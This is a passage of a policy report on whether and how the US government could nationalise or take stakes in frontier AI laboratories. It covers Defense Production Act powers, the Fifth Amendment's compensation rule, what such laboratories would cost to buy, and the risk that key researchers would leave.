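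The Defense Production Act might still allow something close to a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government could compel a company to accept a contract and then direct scarce computing power to that project, so nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would remain private but could no longer compete. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, finds that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides.

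Consent avoids much of the legal difficulty. Harrell points out that Trump, unlike Truman, had the companies' formal agreement when he took stakes in them, even if some agreed under pressure. Few statutes expressly let agencies take shares, but many are broad enough not to forbid it. A company that has signed such a deal is unlikely to sue, although one of Intel's shareholders later did. Harrell expects more lawsuits if the government regularly demands shares in exchange for licences or contracts.

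Buying a whole AI company would be harder for the government. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law authorizes it, and courts might apply that rule to majority stakes. The government also cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. It paid for its Intel stake with grants Congress had already funded, but no such fund exists for buying AI companies.

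### Compensation and cost

Even when a law authorizes the government to take private property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation." In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin applies this rule to Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the shares of the largest AI companies. Sanders called it a one-time tax, but Somin replies that a government could then take anyone's house by calling it a tax, and that taking half a property is still a taking. He cites the Supreme Court's ruling that New York had taken a landlord's property by requiring space on a roof for a cable box.

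Somin opposes public ownership in any form, but the constitutional objection does not depend on that view. Supporters could answer that Congress has wide power to tax. It has never levied a tax like this one, so the courts have not settled where taxation ends and confiscation begins. Somin thinks that pressing companies to hand over shares, as Trump did with Intel, is less obviously unconstitutional.

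Buying a frontier laboratory at full price would be extremely expensive. In early 2026 investors valued such laboratories at about 25 times their annual revenue, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at one of them. Anthropic's revenue was running at almost $47 billion a year that May. At the same multiple, the company would have been worth about $1.2 trillion, thirty times what the CHIPS Act provided for factories. Chessen and Martell estimate that an effort on the scale of Apollo would cost about $100 billion a year today, so buying this one company would cost as much as nearly twelve years of such an effort. Even a 9.9 per cent stake, the size of the government's stake in Intel, would cost about $116 billion.

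The multiple is rough, and the true price could be much lower, particularly if investors lost confidence. A buyer would also take on the company's contracts for computing power, which can run to tens of billions of dollars. Google's laboratory is a different problem because its models are built into products throughout a much larger company. A consortium could avoid most of these costs. One workshop participant noted that it might need only coordination, with the companies continuing to pay for their own work.

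### Staff who can leave

A steel mill seized by the government could still have made steel the next day, but the former engineer argues that a frontier laboratory depends much more on a small number of researchers, whose skills are hard to write down or replace. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and many of the leading researchers are already rich enough to resign on principle. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, but it had still not caught up with the leading laboratories when the essay appeared.

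The essay describes a hypothetical case in which a government forces Anthropic to retrain a model without its ethical limits. The retraining takes twice as long as usual. A few senior safety researchers leave, managers reorganise their teams, and investors begin to worry that the state will take the company's technology. When the company can no longer pay for its computing contracts, the government rescues it and demands board seats and security clearances in return. By then customers and staff have moved to competitors, and the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

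This is a thought experiment by somebody from the industry, and its conclusion depends on there being freer competitors nearby. If the government controlled every American laboratory, researchers would have to go abroad or leave the field. Congress could also make it a crime to disclose what they know, as it did for atomic data in 1946. But much of the relevant knowledge is already public or in other countries, and laboratories employ many foreigners who could not easily obtain clearances.

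Events in 2026 tested only the early part of the scenario. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in the autumn despite its clashes with the government. But the government had not forced the company to retrain a model, which is the step that leads to the resignations in the essay.
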